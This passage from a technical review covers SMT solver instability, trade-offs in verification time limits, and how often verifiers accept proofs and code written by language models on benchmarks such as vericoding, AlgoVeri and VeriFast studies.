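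New solver versions can also break proofs. Between Z3 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Two small changes to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" formula accounted for 192 of them. Z3's developers later corrected this, but Shah and colleagues report that some proofs in six Verus projects, and in Verus's own library, failed after Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0. Longer time limits help only a little, since the share of unstable queries in two Dafny projects stayed about the same when the limit rose from 60 to 150 seconds.

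An unstable query can fail quickly, with the solver returning "unknown", or run until the time limit. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined a failing version of each of 615 unstable queries from Dafny, F\* and Verus projects. Of these, 129 failed quickly and 486 timed out. For the Dafny and F\* queries, the median number of quantifier instances was 4,587 in the quick failures and 270,396 in the timeouts. The quick failures probably lacked an instance that the proof needed, while the timeouts had far too many.

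Bounded model checkers also produce unstable queries, although their formulas normally contain no "for all". Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested queries from the bounded checker ESBMC, the symbolic execution tool KLEE and an annual solver competition. They shuffled the assertions to make 60,000 query versions and gave the solvers 20 minutes for each.

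They measure instability with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. If the versions take 10 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the CV is 1. Dividing by the mean prevents a query from looking unstable just because it takes longer. They call a query unstable if they are 95% confident that its CV is at least 1. If some versions time out, they use a success-rate test like Mariposa's instead.

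| Source of queries | Solver | Unstable, random selection | Unstable, hard selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | Z3 | 8% | 29% |
| ESBMC | cvc5 | 6% | 9% |
| KLEE | Z3 | 0% | 1% |
| KLEE | cvc5 | 9% | 7% |
| Competition | Z3 | 5% | 14% |
| Competition | cvc5 | 6% | 12% |

Among queries whose versions all finished, those that took longer on average also varied more in time. In some cases the original order took nearly 16 minutes and another order almost no time. Evans and colleagues chose the hard queries because at least one solver had timed out on them, which favours queries that are sensitive to order. The 29% figure for ESBMC therefore isn't typical of bounded checking.

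Triggers can't explain these results if there are no "for all" statements. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2025) point to another mechanism in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*. When several cases look equally good to explore next, a solver typically chooses between them by their order in the input. A different order can lead to a different search, which may take exponentially longer.

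### Attempts to reduce instability

If irrelevant facts cause many of the failures, removing them should help. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving Z3 only the facts that a successful proof had used, and 78.3% of 545 unstable queries became stable. But those facts are known only after a proof has succeeded, so the researchers built Shake, a tool that estimates which facts are relevant.

Shake starts with the set of symbols in the statement to be proved. It selects the facts that share a symbol with this set, adds their symbols to the set, and repeats. It selects a "for all" fact only when the set contains all the symbols of one of the fact's triggers. A fact's distance from the statement is the round in which Shake first selects it. In the Dafny version of Komodo, the median query had facts up to distance 8, but its proof needed none beyond distance 2.

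When Shake removed facts beyond the necessary distance, 29.7% of the unstable queries became stable on Z3. On cvc5, 41.3% of a different set of unstable queries became stable. Of a sample of stable queries, 98.9% stayed stable on Z3. The necessary distance comes from an earlier successful proof, so Shake, used this way, can protect a finished proof against small edits but can't help with a proof that has never succeeded.

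Cazamariposas looks for the axiom that causes a failure by comparing a successful version of the query with a failed one. After a quick "unknown", it looks for axioms whose instances appear in the successful proof but not the failed attempt, and adds those instances to the query. After a timeout, it looks for an axiom that led to many unnecessary instances, either directly or by triggering others, and deletes it or replaces it with the few instances the successful proof used. These edits only add consequences of existing axioms or remove assumptions, so a proof of the edited query also proves the original.

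Cazamariposas stabilised 431 of the 615 unstable queries (70%), including 375 with a single edit. In one Verus proof, an unrelated function from another software package caused the instability, and hiding the function's definition fixed it. A developer would have had trouble finding the cause because the file imported 27 packages. The tool works only if at least one version of the query succeeds, and someone still has to translate the repair into a change to the source code.

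Input normalization is instead meant to turn all equivalent versions of a query into the same text. Amrollahi and colleagues sort the assertions by structure, ignoring names, then rename the symbols in order of appearance and sort again. A perfect version would remove all instability caused by renaming and reordering, but it would be as hard to compute as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Their approximate method added less than 0.8% to the total time.

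The evidence on the benefits of normalization is mixed. Amrollahi and colleagues made ten versions of each query, added up the solving times in ten separate runs and measured how much the totals differed. Normalization reduced the variation in every group of queries, from 264 to 60 seconds for the Dafny version of Komodo but only from 559 to 545 seconds for DICE\*. These totals can hide opposite changes in individual queries. In the Cazamariposas paper, Zhou and colleagues report that normalization reduced instability by 20% in one Mariposa project but raised it by 76% in another and by 4% overall. A standard form makes the result more predictable, but the solver may still fail on that form.

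Verus lets users add a "for all" lemma, or a whole group of them, to one proof or an entire module with a `broadcast use` line. Bai and colleagues added 49 facts about lists, sets and similar data that Dafny always includes and Verus leaves out by default. In four projects, this reduced the number of assertions developers had to write by 2% to 9%, but about 2% of the functions took at least twice as long to verify. The worst slowdown in each project was between 3 and 19 times. Users can avoid most of this slowdown by adding facts only where they are useful.

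Before comparing the number of assertions, Bai and colleagues removed those that Verus didn't need, which was more than half. They also ran Mariposa on the projects' 2,875 queries. The original proofs had seven unstable queries, the shortened proofs had 31, and the shortened proofs with the extra facts had 25. Most of the increase came from removing assertions, and the comparison between the two shortened sets doesn't support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that extra facts slightly increase instability in most projects. An assertion that isn't necessary for a proof may still make the proof more stable.

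Shah and colleagues wrote a new solver, Sundance, only for program verification. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3, and uses few heuristics. It also finds all the trigger matches for a round before adding any instances, so the order in which it adds instances doesn't affect that round's matches.

Sundance solved 90.2% of 4,086 Verus queries that its developers hadn't used while building it, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Z3 solved 99.8%, or 97.7% when it also had to produce a proof that another program could check, as Sundance always does. On Dafny queries, Sundance solved 73.7% and Z3 without proofs solved 98.0%. The comparison favours Z3 because developers had already adjusted all these programs until Z3 accepted them. Shah and colleagues did not measure stability, so whether a simpler solver is also more stable remains untested.

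### Unstable proofs in a repair loop

A language model in a repair loop changes its program after each failed check. If the check failed because of instability, the code and the proof may both have been correct, and the next change may make them worse. The model may also rename a variable or move a lemma while fixing something else, and so cause a part of the proof that had already passed to fail. The verifier then reports a failure in a part that contains no mistake.

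A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. All the versions Mariposa creates have the same meaning, so proving one establishes the property for all of them, even if the others time out. A repair loop could therefore check several equivalent versions before asking the model for a change. Changing only the random seed isn't enough. In the Dafny version of Komodo, new seeds alone exposed 3.9% of the unstable queries, compared with 6.8% for renaming alone and 36.9% for reordering alone.

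The type of failure can also guide the repair. If the solver quickly returns "unknown", the model can add an assertion that supplies the missing instance, whereas hiding unnecessary definitions is more promising after a long timeout. But repeated failure can also mean the statement is false, as it was in all seven persistent failures that Wesselink and colleagues tested.

Repair loops may also tend to keep unstable proofs, because they stop at the first success. Suppose 10% of the equivalent versions of a proof succeed, and the model submits 20 of them at random. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but the accepted proof would probably fail again after the next harmless edit. Removing unnecessary hints afterwards, as Faria and colleagues did, could make the proof even less stable, judging by the four Verus projects.

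Mariposa, Shake and Cazamariposas all tested stability on queries from developers' projects, most of them finished and cleaned up, and none tested proofs written by language models. So we can't use the 2.6% figure to estimate how many of a model's failed attempts were correct, or how many of its accepted proofs would still pass if a variable were renamed.

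## How much more is decided when the time limit is raised?

The simplest response to a timeout is to run the check again with a longer limit. In the most detailed trial on generated programs, this worked well up to a limit of about ten seconds. After that, each further verdict took minutes or hours of computing.

### A thousand programs at five time limits

Before labelling version 2 of FormAI, their collection of generated C programs, Tihanyi and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings on 1,000 randomly chosen programs. Five of these combinations used k-induction and differed only in the time limit per program. The last column gives the extra total running time per additional program decided.

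| Time limit | Success | Violation | Timeout | Total running time | Cost of each further program decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 474 | 336 | 177 | 13 minutes | – |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 430 | 57 | 1.4 hours | 35 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 494 | 448 | 45 | 3.6 hours | 11 minutes |
| 100 seconds | 486 | 468 | 33 | 10.9 hours | 36 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 471 | 491 | 25 | 28.3 hours | 2.2 hours |

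Coverage rose from 81.0% with a 1-second limit to 93.0% with a 10-second limit, but only to 96.2% with a 300-second limit. In each run, 13 programs ended in an error.

Programs that already had a verdict at 10 seconds must have used most of the 26.9 hours added between the 10-second and 300-second runs. Only 57 programs timed out at 10 seconds, and even if each had used all 290 additional seconds, they would account for only 4.6 of those hours. The rest was probably used because ESBMC was looking for every violation in a program, not just the first. The number of violations it found rose from 1,432 to 1,678. A user who only wants to know whether a program has a violation could stop at the first one. Raising the limit from 100 to 300 seconds would then add at most 14 minutes of running time for each additional program decided.

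### Successes that disappear

When the time limit was raised from 10 to 300 seconds, the number of successes fell from 500 to 471. This is odd, because a proof found in 10 seconds is still valid after 300. The number of programs with violations rose by 61, while the number of timeouts fell by only 32, so at least 29 programs must have lost their "success" verdict.

Tihanyi and colleagues don't explain this fall, which occurred only with k-induction. In their runs with a fixed unwinding bound of 1, 2 or 3, successes rose with every increase in the time limit. With a bound of 2, for example, they rose from 404 at 1 second to 505 at 1,000 seconds. Some of k-induction's early successes were therefore probably not complete proofs. Bugs in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, some of which the researchers reported, could cause this.

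For the full collection, Tihanyi and colleagues raised the limit to 500 seconds and allowed unlimited k-induction steps. On the same 1,000 programs, these settings reduced successes again, to 416, and raised violations to 519. That left 65 programs undecided, up from 38 at 300 seconds, even though the checker had more time. This may be because some programs that had received a verdict at the old step limit now ran until they timed out.

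The trial is also a poor guide to how much of FormAI can be decided within a given time limit. With the same settings, 41.6% of the trial programs passed and 6.5% were undecided, compared with 8.27% and almost 30% in the full collection. A random sample of 1,000 programs would not differ this much by chance. Running 192 checks in parallel may have caused more timeouts in the full collection, but it can't explain why the share of programs with violations was higher too. The trial is better evidence of how steeply running time rises.

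Memory also limits how long each check can run. Tihanyi and colleagues stopped at 500 seconds because running 192 longer checks at once would have needed more than the machine's 1.5 terabytes of memory, which allows about 8 gigabytes per check.

### A larger bound can use up the extra time

The runs with a fixed bound show how quickly a deeper search cancels the benefit of a longer limit:

| Unwinding bound | Timeouts at 10 seconds | Timeouts at 100 seconds | Timeouts at 1,000 seconds | Programs with violations at 1,000 seconds |
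|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 30 | 21 | 428 |
| 2 | 187 | 96 | 70 | 407 |
| 3 | 281 | 158 | 94 | 390 |

A search with a bound of 3 covers everything a search with a bound of 1 covers, but it found violations in fewer programs, presumably because the checker ran out of time on the larger formulas. With a bound of 10 and a limit of 1 second, 684 of the 1,000 programs timed out.

The search method made a bigger difference than the time limit. With a 10-second limit, 887 programs timed out when ESBMC had no bound and didn't search gradually, compared with 57 under k-induction. At 30 seconds, a mode that also raises the bound gradually but has no inductive step gave the same counts as k-induction. The benefit at that limit therefore seems to come from starting with a small bound, not from the inductive step.

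Mahmud and colleagues saw a similar effect in VulBench-CPP, their collection of C++ competition programs. In the first run on the unedited code, with a bound of 10 and a limit of 60 seconds, ESBMC decided 21.7% of the programs and found violations in 1,103. In a rerun with a bound of 20 and a limit of 120 seconds, it decided only 16.8% and found violations in 832. Doubling the bound quadruples the copies of a loop nested inside another, so doubling the time is not enough. Both settings changed at once, so the rerun doesn't show how many programs ESBMC would have decided in 120 seconds with the original bound.

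### Seconds are not a fixed amount of work

Mahmud and colleagues also ran one configuration twice, and the two runs disagreed on 537 of the 8,918 programs, or 6%. They attribute this to machine load. In the FormAI trial, raising the limit from 10 to 300 seconds increased coverage by only 3.2 percentage points. A difference that small between two settings may reflect how busy the machine was, although disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total.

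A *wall-clock limit* stops a check after a set amount of real time, including time when other programs are using the processor. Suppose a proof needs 25 million solver steps and an otherwise idle machine performs one million steps per second (the numbers are invented). The proof takes 25 seconds and finishes within a 30-second limit. If other checks slow the solver to half speed, the same proof needs 50 seconds and times out. A limit on processor time doesn't count time spent waiting for the processor, but the result still depends on the processor's speed and on competition for memory.

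A *deterministic resource limit* counts the solver's internal steps instead of elapsed time. With a limit of 30 million steps, the proof in the example passes on both the idle and the busy machine. The SMT-LIB standard defines an optional limit of this kind and requires that, with it set, repeated runs of the same commands on the same machine give the same answer. Z3 has such a counter, and Dafny lets users set a limit on it.

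A step limit has drawbacks. Steps differ in how long they take, so the limit doesn't guarantee that a check ends by a particular time. Different solvers count different things, and a new version of the same solver may need a different number of steps. The limit doesn't remove solver instability either, because renaming a variable can change the number of steps a proof needs. But if a repair loop uses a step limit, an unchanged program won't pass in one round and time out in the next just because the machine was busy.

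### Deductive tools at longer limits

Wei and colleagues, who built the invariant generator Quokka, compared UAutomizer, a verifier that finds invariants without a language model, with three earlier tools that use one, on the test sets from those tools' papers. The table gives the number of programs solved within each time limit.

| Test set | Verifier | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
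|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv, 316 programs | LaM4Inv | 144 | 286 | 295 | 299 |
| | UAutomizer | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy, 469 programs | Loopy | 0 | 133 | 353 | 403 |
| | UAutomizer | 372 | 403 | 411 | 413 |
| LEMUR, 47 programs | LEMUR | 2 | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| | UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first test set, UAutomizer solved no more programs in 600 seconds than in 10. LaM4Inv solved fewer than half as many as UAutomizer at 10 seconds but the same number at 600. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the time limit. Tools that call a language model and a solver several times need minutes to finish those calls, so they gain far more from a longer limit.

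UAutomizer scores zero on the third test set because LEMUR's developers chose programs it couldn't solve in 600 seconds. Wei and colleagues therefore picked 50 other programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve within 600 seconds. LEMUR, which uses UAutomizer as its solver and supplies it with suggested invariants, proved 12 of them within the same limit.

On programs that UAutomizer can solve by itself, an invariant mainly saves time. Quokka tried eight invariants from GPT-5.2 for each of 866 programs and kept the one that led to the fastest proof. With a 30-second limit, it solved 41 programs that UAutomizer had not solved in that time. That number fell to 25 at 60 seconds, seven at 250 seconds and three at 500 seconds.

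With a single invariant per program, Quokka solved 710 of the 866 programs with a 500-second limit, 761 with 1,200 seconds and 763 with 1,800. Adding two worked examples to GPT-5.2's prompt also raised the number to 763, with the limit still at 500 seconds.

Changing the solver can remove timeouts without producing more proofs. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, had three models annotate C programs in ACSL, the specification language of Frama-C. Each model had one attempt per program, with no feedback. Frama-C then sent the verification conditions to four solvers, which timed out this often:

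| Model that wrote the annotations | Alt-Ergo | Z3 | CVC5 | CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 272 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130 | 22 | 23 | 13 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 92 | 77 | 0 | 0 |

For GPT-5.2's annotations, Alt-Ergo timed out 34 times as often as CVC4 but proved almost the same average share of conditions per program (81.0%, compared with 81.6% for CVC4). For OLMo's annotations, all four solvers averaged 83.1%, although two of them never timed out. CVC4 and CVC5 probably stopped quickly without a proof on many of the conditions where Alt-Ergo timed out. If so, Alt-Ergo would have proved few additional conditions with more time.

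These averages give every program the same weight, so they could hide differences in programs with many conditions. Beg and colleagues also don't state the time limit, which makes the number of timeouts hard to compare with other studies.

Dafny's developers reached a similar view from experience. Their tool, described in *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014), gave the solver 10 seconds by default and let users raise the limit. They found that a longer limit rarely helped when the proof lacked information. Timeouts were common while a user was still working on a proof, especially one with large recursive functions or products of unknowns, and checks usually became fast again once the user supplied the missing facts. They describe this as a subjective impression, and solvers have improved a great deal since 2014, but the results from Quokka and the ACSL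 study are consistent with it.

### Many short checks or a few long ones

A repair loop divides its time between checking programs and writing new ones. In *Dissect-and-Restore*, Wang and colleagues allowed 20 seconds for each Dafny check and 500 seconds for each run. Even if the model answered instantly, a run could fit at most 25 checks that used the full 20 seconds. If the limit were 100 seconds per check, a run could fit only five checks that used the full time.

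Let g be the time the model needs to write an attempt, L the time limit for a check, and p the probability that an attempt passes within that limit. If every failed check uses its full limit, a budget B pays for n = B/(g + L) attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Raising the limit from L₁ to L₂ changes p₁ to p₂, and it improves the overall chance of success only if

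1 − p₂ < (1 − p₁)ʳ, where r = (g + L₂)/(g + L₁).

Suppose 10% of attempts pass within 20 seconds and the model takes negligible time to write each one. A limit of 100 seconds makes each failure take five times as long, so r = 5. The longer limit is worthwhile only if more than 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of attempts pass within it. If the model needs 100 seconds to write each attempt, r is only 200/120, and the threshold falls to 16%.

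Short checks are therefore most useful when the model answers quickly. GPT-5.2 needed about one second to write an invariant for Quokka, so checking took almost all the time. Writing a whole program or a long proof takes longer, so saving a few seconds per check makes less difference. The formula also overstates how much time a long limit adds if most wrong attempts fail quickly. In Faria and colleagues' Dafny experiments, only about 13% of checks timed out.

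Assuming that attempts are independent favours short checks too much, because models repeat answers, and a repeated answer adds no new chance of success. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, write programs that satisfy a formal specification. The model received the same prompt each time, without error messages. On 171 tasks about protocols for distributed systems, only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers were distinct. On one task with recursive functions, it gave only two distinct answers in 516 attempts. Egolf and colleagues stored earlier results for these tasks and skipped the check when an answer was repeated.

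Egolf and colleagues also examined whether correct programs had been counted as failures because time ran out before they were checked. In one set of 433 tasks, Qwen had to design a state machine whose outputs respond to its inputs in a specified way. It had ten minutes per task for writing and checking, and it failed on 383. In 276 of these failures, the final candidate was still unchecked at the deadline. The researchers checked all 276 afterwards and found that every one was wrong, 134 because of syntax errors and 142 because they violated the specification. In another set of tasks, two of 52 unchecked candidates were correct. Time for one more check would have turned two of these 328 failures into successes.

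GPT-5 had one attempt at each of the 433 state machines. It wrote 361 candidates, of which 229 passed and 41 timed out during checking. Egolf and colleagues reran the checks on those 41 with ten minutes for each, and all of them timed out again.

Raising the total time limit can still help when it allows more attempts. Wang and colleagues raised the limit per run from 500 to 1,500 seconds for eight complex programs, and they report no change to the 20-second limit on individual checks. Their system, Prometheus, averaged between 725 and 1,396 seconds on each of three programs it solved, so the original limit would have cut off at least some of the successful runs.

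A loop can also check more within a fixed time limit by not repeating work. Leino and Wüstholz had Dafny reuse stored results for the parts of a program that an edit doesn't affect, which cut the time to check five versions of a 1,736-line program from 510 seconds to 123. Running checks in parallel also helps, until they compete for processors and memory. Quokka makes two checks for each invariant, and its results stopped improving beyond eight invariants per program for this reason.

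### When to wait and when to change the query

Wei and colleagues examined 50 of Quokka's timeouts by hand, which gives a rough idea of how often more time is the right remedy:

| What they found | Cases | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant was the same as the target property, or nearly so | 23 | A different invariant |
| The invariant was true but too weak to help | 9 | A stronger invariant |
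| The invariant was false | 7 | A correct invariant |
| The target property was false | 6 | A change to the program or specification |
| The invariant was strong, but the check was still too slow | 5 | More time or a simpler query |

More time is an obvious remedy in only five of the 50 cases. The sample is small and covers one tool, but it suggests that a repair loop should normally look for a better invariant or lemma before it raises the limit.

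A longer limit makes more sense when there is independent reason to believe that the statement being checked is true. Egolf and colleagues also tested ltlsynt, a conventional tool whose method guarantees that the state machines it produces are correct. It produced 396, but the separate checker timed out on 42 of them after ten minutes. Rewriting those 42 because of the timeout would have been a mistake, as would rewriting a finished proof that passed yesterday and times out today on a busier machine.

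When many programs need checking, a long time limit is practical if only the difficult ones get it. In the FormAI trial, checking all 1,000 programs for 10 seconds and then giving the 57 that timed out another 300 seconds each would have taken at most 6.2 hours, instead of 28.3. But this schedule is safe only if the tool's quick successes are real proofs, because it would never recheck the programs that passed in the first 10 seconds, including the 29 or more that later lost their "success" verdict.

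Starting with a small bound is better for finding bugs, because the checker reported violations in more programs with a small bound than with a larger one under the same time limit.

Sometimes a different kind of tool makes the problem easy. One of the programs that timed out in Quokka adds up the fifth powers 1⁵ + 2⁵ + … and checks the running total x against a formula in each round:

12x = 2y⁶ + 6y⁵ + 5y⁴ − y².

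GPT-5.2 or one of the other models proposed the invariant c = y for two counters that both start at 0 and go up by 1 each round. The invariant is clearly true, but UAutomizer could not prove it within the time limit. The program allows at most five rounds, so a bounded checker can unroll the loop. Each copy of the loop body then has known values for x and y, and the checker only has to evaluate the formula for each integer y from 0 to 5.

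## How often does a verifier accept what models write for single functions?

Published acceptance rates for generated code range from near zero to 98%, largely because the studies give the model different amounts of work, from annotating a finished program to writing the specification, code and proof. The rates also depend on the verifier, the model and the number of attempts.

### The vericoding benchmark

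*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating verified code from a formal specification. Most tasks require a single function, and solutions typically need fewer than 100 lines.

The model received the specification without a plain-language description and wrote both the code and its proof. It had up to five attempts per task (ten for one difficult set, BigNum) and received the error messages after each failed check. A script rejected outputs that used known tricks for skipping a proof.

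Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. A user with a single model would have had much less success:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
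| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| – VerifiedCogen tasks | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| – HumanEval tasks | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| – Verina tasks | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| – NumPy tasks with a new Lean feature | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| – BigNum tasks | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications. At least one model solved 41.8% of those.

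### Why the three languages are hard to compare

The tasks differ across the three columns, even where they share a source. Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to translate most specifications from one language to another. For the HumanEval tasks, the Lean column uses specifications people wrote for another benchmark, CLEVER. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

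The mix of tasks also affects the averages. The 603 NumPy tasks in the table use a recent Lean feature for reasoning about programs, and the models had probably seen little of it in training. Without these tasks, the Lean rate would be about 33% instead of 27%.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer comparison because experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages. It covers 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting methods and operations on balanced trees. The table shows the share of solutions that the verifier accepted. The figures in brackets count only accepted solutions that a language model also judged to implement the requested algorithm, without tricks for skipping the proof.

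| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% (42.9%) | 14.3% (11.7%) | 23.4% (11.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% (40.3%) | 26.0% (24.7%) | 9.1% (7.8%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% (28.6%) | 13.0% (10.4%) | 26.0% (14.3%) |

Every model has its highest acceptance rate in Dafny, so Dafny's advantage in the vericoding benchmark can't come only from easier tasks. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash has the best rates in Dafny and Verus, but they are below the 67.5% and 30.9% that the best single models reached in the vericoding benchmark, even though those models are older. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the algorithms, which require reasoning about a whole data structure or graph. In Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex's acceptance rate of 23.4% is above the vericoding benchmark's best of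 17.9%, but it falls to 11.7% after the second check.

Much of Dafny's lead probably comes from leaving less work to the model. A Verus proof must rule out overflow, which can't occur with Dafny's integers, and a Lean proof usually needs explicit steps where the other two rely on a solver. Zhao and colleagues saw these differences in Gemini 3 Flash's errors. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, such errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas that don't exist.

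Training data may matter too, but none of these studies isolates its effect. In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) used the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to add missing proof annotations to programs based on HumanEval. It succeeded on 86% of the programs in Dafny, 66% in Nagini (a verifier for Python) and 45% in Verus. Shefer and colleagues attribute the higher success rate in Dafny to the larger amount of Dafny code available for training.

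Their error counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In Verus, type errors made up 60% of the errors in the six most common categories, which is consistent with a model having seen little Verus code. Timeouts were the most common problem in Nagini, with 468 cases, but weren't among Dafny's six most common errors. More training data might help a model avoid some timeouts, but the verifier's design also affects how hard the queries are. The three sets of programs also differ, with 132 in Dafny, 106 in Nagini and 55 in Verus.

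### What more attempts add

Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all tasks. With n recorded attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the usual estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random include a success. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

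The average success rate doesn't determine pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds in half of all its attempts. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, pass@5 is 97%. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, pass@5 is 50%.

The results of Faria and colleagues, whose models had to restore the annotations of 110 Dafny programs, are close to the second case. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 46.4% of the programs at the first attempt. If each program had had that chance of success, five attempts would have solved 96%, but they solved only 51.8%. The model kept failing on the same programs until it saw the verifier's messages:

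| Model | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts with feedback | Ten attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 50.9% | 57.3% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4% | 51.8% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 32.7% | 43.6% | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0% | 32.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 29.1% | 30.9% | 34.5% |

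The combination reached 98.2% after eight attempts, but each attempt used both models, so a program could require up to 16 outputs. It failed only on fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, whose human-written proofs need four and ten lemmas respectively. Helper assertions and lemmas in the human solution were the best sign of a difficult program. In a statistical model of all the results, each additional one lowered the odds of success by about 44%, compared with 7% for each additional line of code.

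Faria and colleagues also sorted the failed outputs. They counted an output as a syntax error if Dafny couldn't parse it or resolve its names and types. For the others, they merged the model's annotations with the human solution and classed the output as incomplete if the merged program passed. The remaining failures were either timeouts or "potentially incorrect". Syntax errors made up 27% of GPT-4's outputs and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. By the earlier estimate, roughly 13% of all checks timed out.

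Feedback helps some models more than others. In AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving after three or four. Zhao and colleagues compared long repair sequences with independent attempts for GPT-OSS-120B, using the same total number of outputs for each. The repair sequences did no better and often did worse.

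### Programs with pointers

Acceptance rates are much lower when the proof has to track memory in detail. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 C functions with VeriFast, a verifier that uses *separation logic*. This logic describes the parts of memory a function may use and requires them not to overlap.

One example is a 16-line function that adds an element to the end of a linked list. Its precondition states that `head` points to a list without cycles. Before the code can read the first element, the proof must "open" this statement to reveal the memory locations behind it, then "close" it again before the function returns. A lemma must also show that two adjoining list segments form one longer segment. The complete proof takes 34 lines, about twice as many as the code.

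Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each received three versions of every function, with different amounts of specification. They wrote one output per version and had no chance to repair it. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%). The rate was 24.6% when the model received only a plain-language description and 39.9% when it received the fullest formal contracts. It fell sharply for functions that needed more proof structure:

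| Kind of function | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Other functions that use pointers | 51.2% |
| Functions with recursive descriptions of memory, such as lists | 30.9% |
| Concurrent functions | 12.3% |
| Functions with loops | 11.4% |

Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of the failed outputs by hand and recorded 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logic errors, such as an invariant that was too weak, and 23% were syntax or type errors. In the remaining 71%, the annotations were logically sound but lacked something VeriFast needs, often an "open" or "close". VeriFast has an option that adds some of these automatically, and it would have fixed 39.4% of the "open" and "close" errors. The 31.4% rate therefore probably understates what the same models could achieve with this option and a repair loop, and all three models are now out of date.

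### When the model also writes the specification

Some of the lowest acceptance rates come from VerifyThisBench, in which models write the specification, code and proof. Its 154 tasks come from the VerifyThis competitions of 2011 to 2024, where human contestants have 90 minutes for each challenge. Deng and colleagues tested nine models with seven verification tools. Averaged over the tools, the best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% of the checks on the first attempt and 9.37% within five.

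Such an average is hard to interpret, as the results for individual tools show. Within five attempts, o3-mini passed 25.3% of tasks with the bounded model checker CBMC, 21.4% with Verus, 9.7% with Dafny and none with VeriFast. CBMC's high rate may partly reflect weak specifications, since the language model chooses what to assert and CBMC can check a program without loop invariants. In an easier version of the tasks that gave models part of a human solution, DeepSeek's V3 model had the best result, 16.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

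Shefer and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from writing the specification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86% of their Dafny tasks when it was given the specification and had to write the code and proof, and also 86% when it had the code too. It solved 29% when it had only a description and the function's signature. But in that setting its specification also had to imply the reference specification, so a reasonable alternative reading of the description could count as a failure.

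Newer models write code far more reliably than proofs, at least for Verus. *VeriContest* contains 946 competition problems in Rust. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 92.2% of them when it only had to write code from the description. When the model received the correct code and specification and had to add the proof annotations, Verus accepted its proofs for 14.0% of the problems. The benchmark's developers first published these results in May 2026, so they don't show what later systems can do.

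### Newer results in Lean

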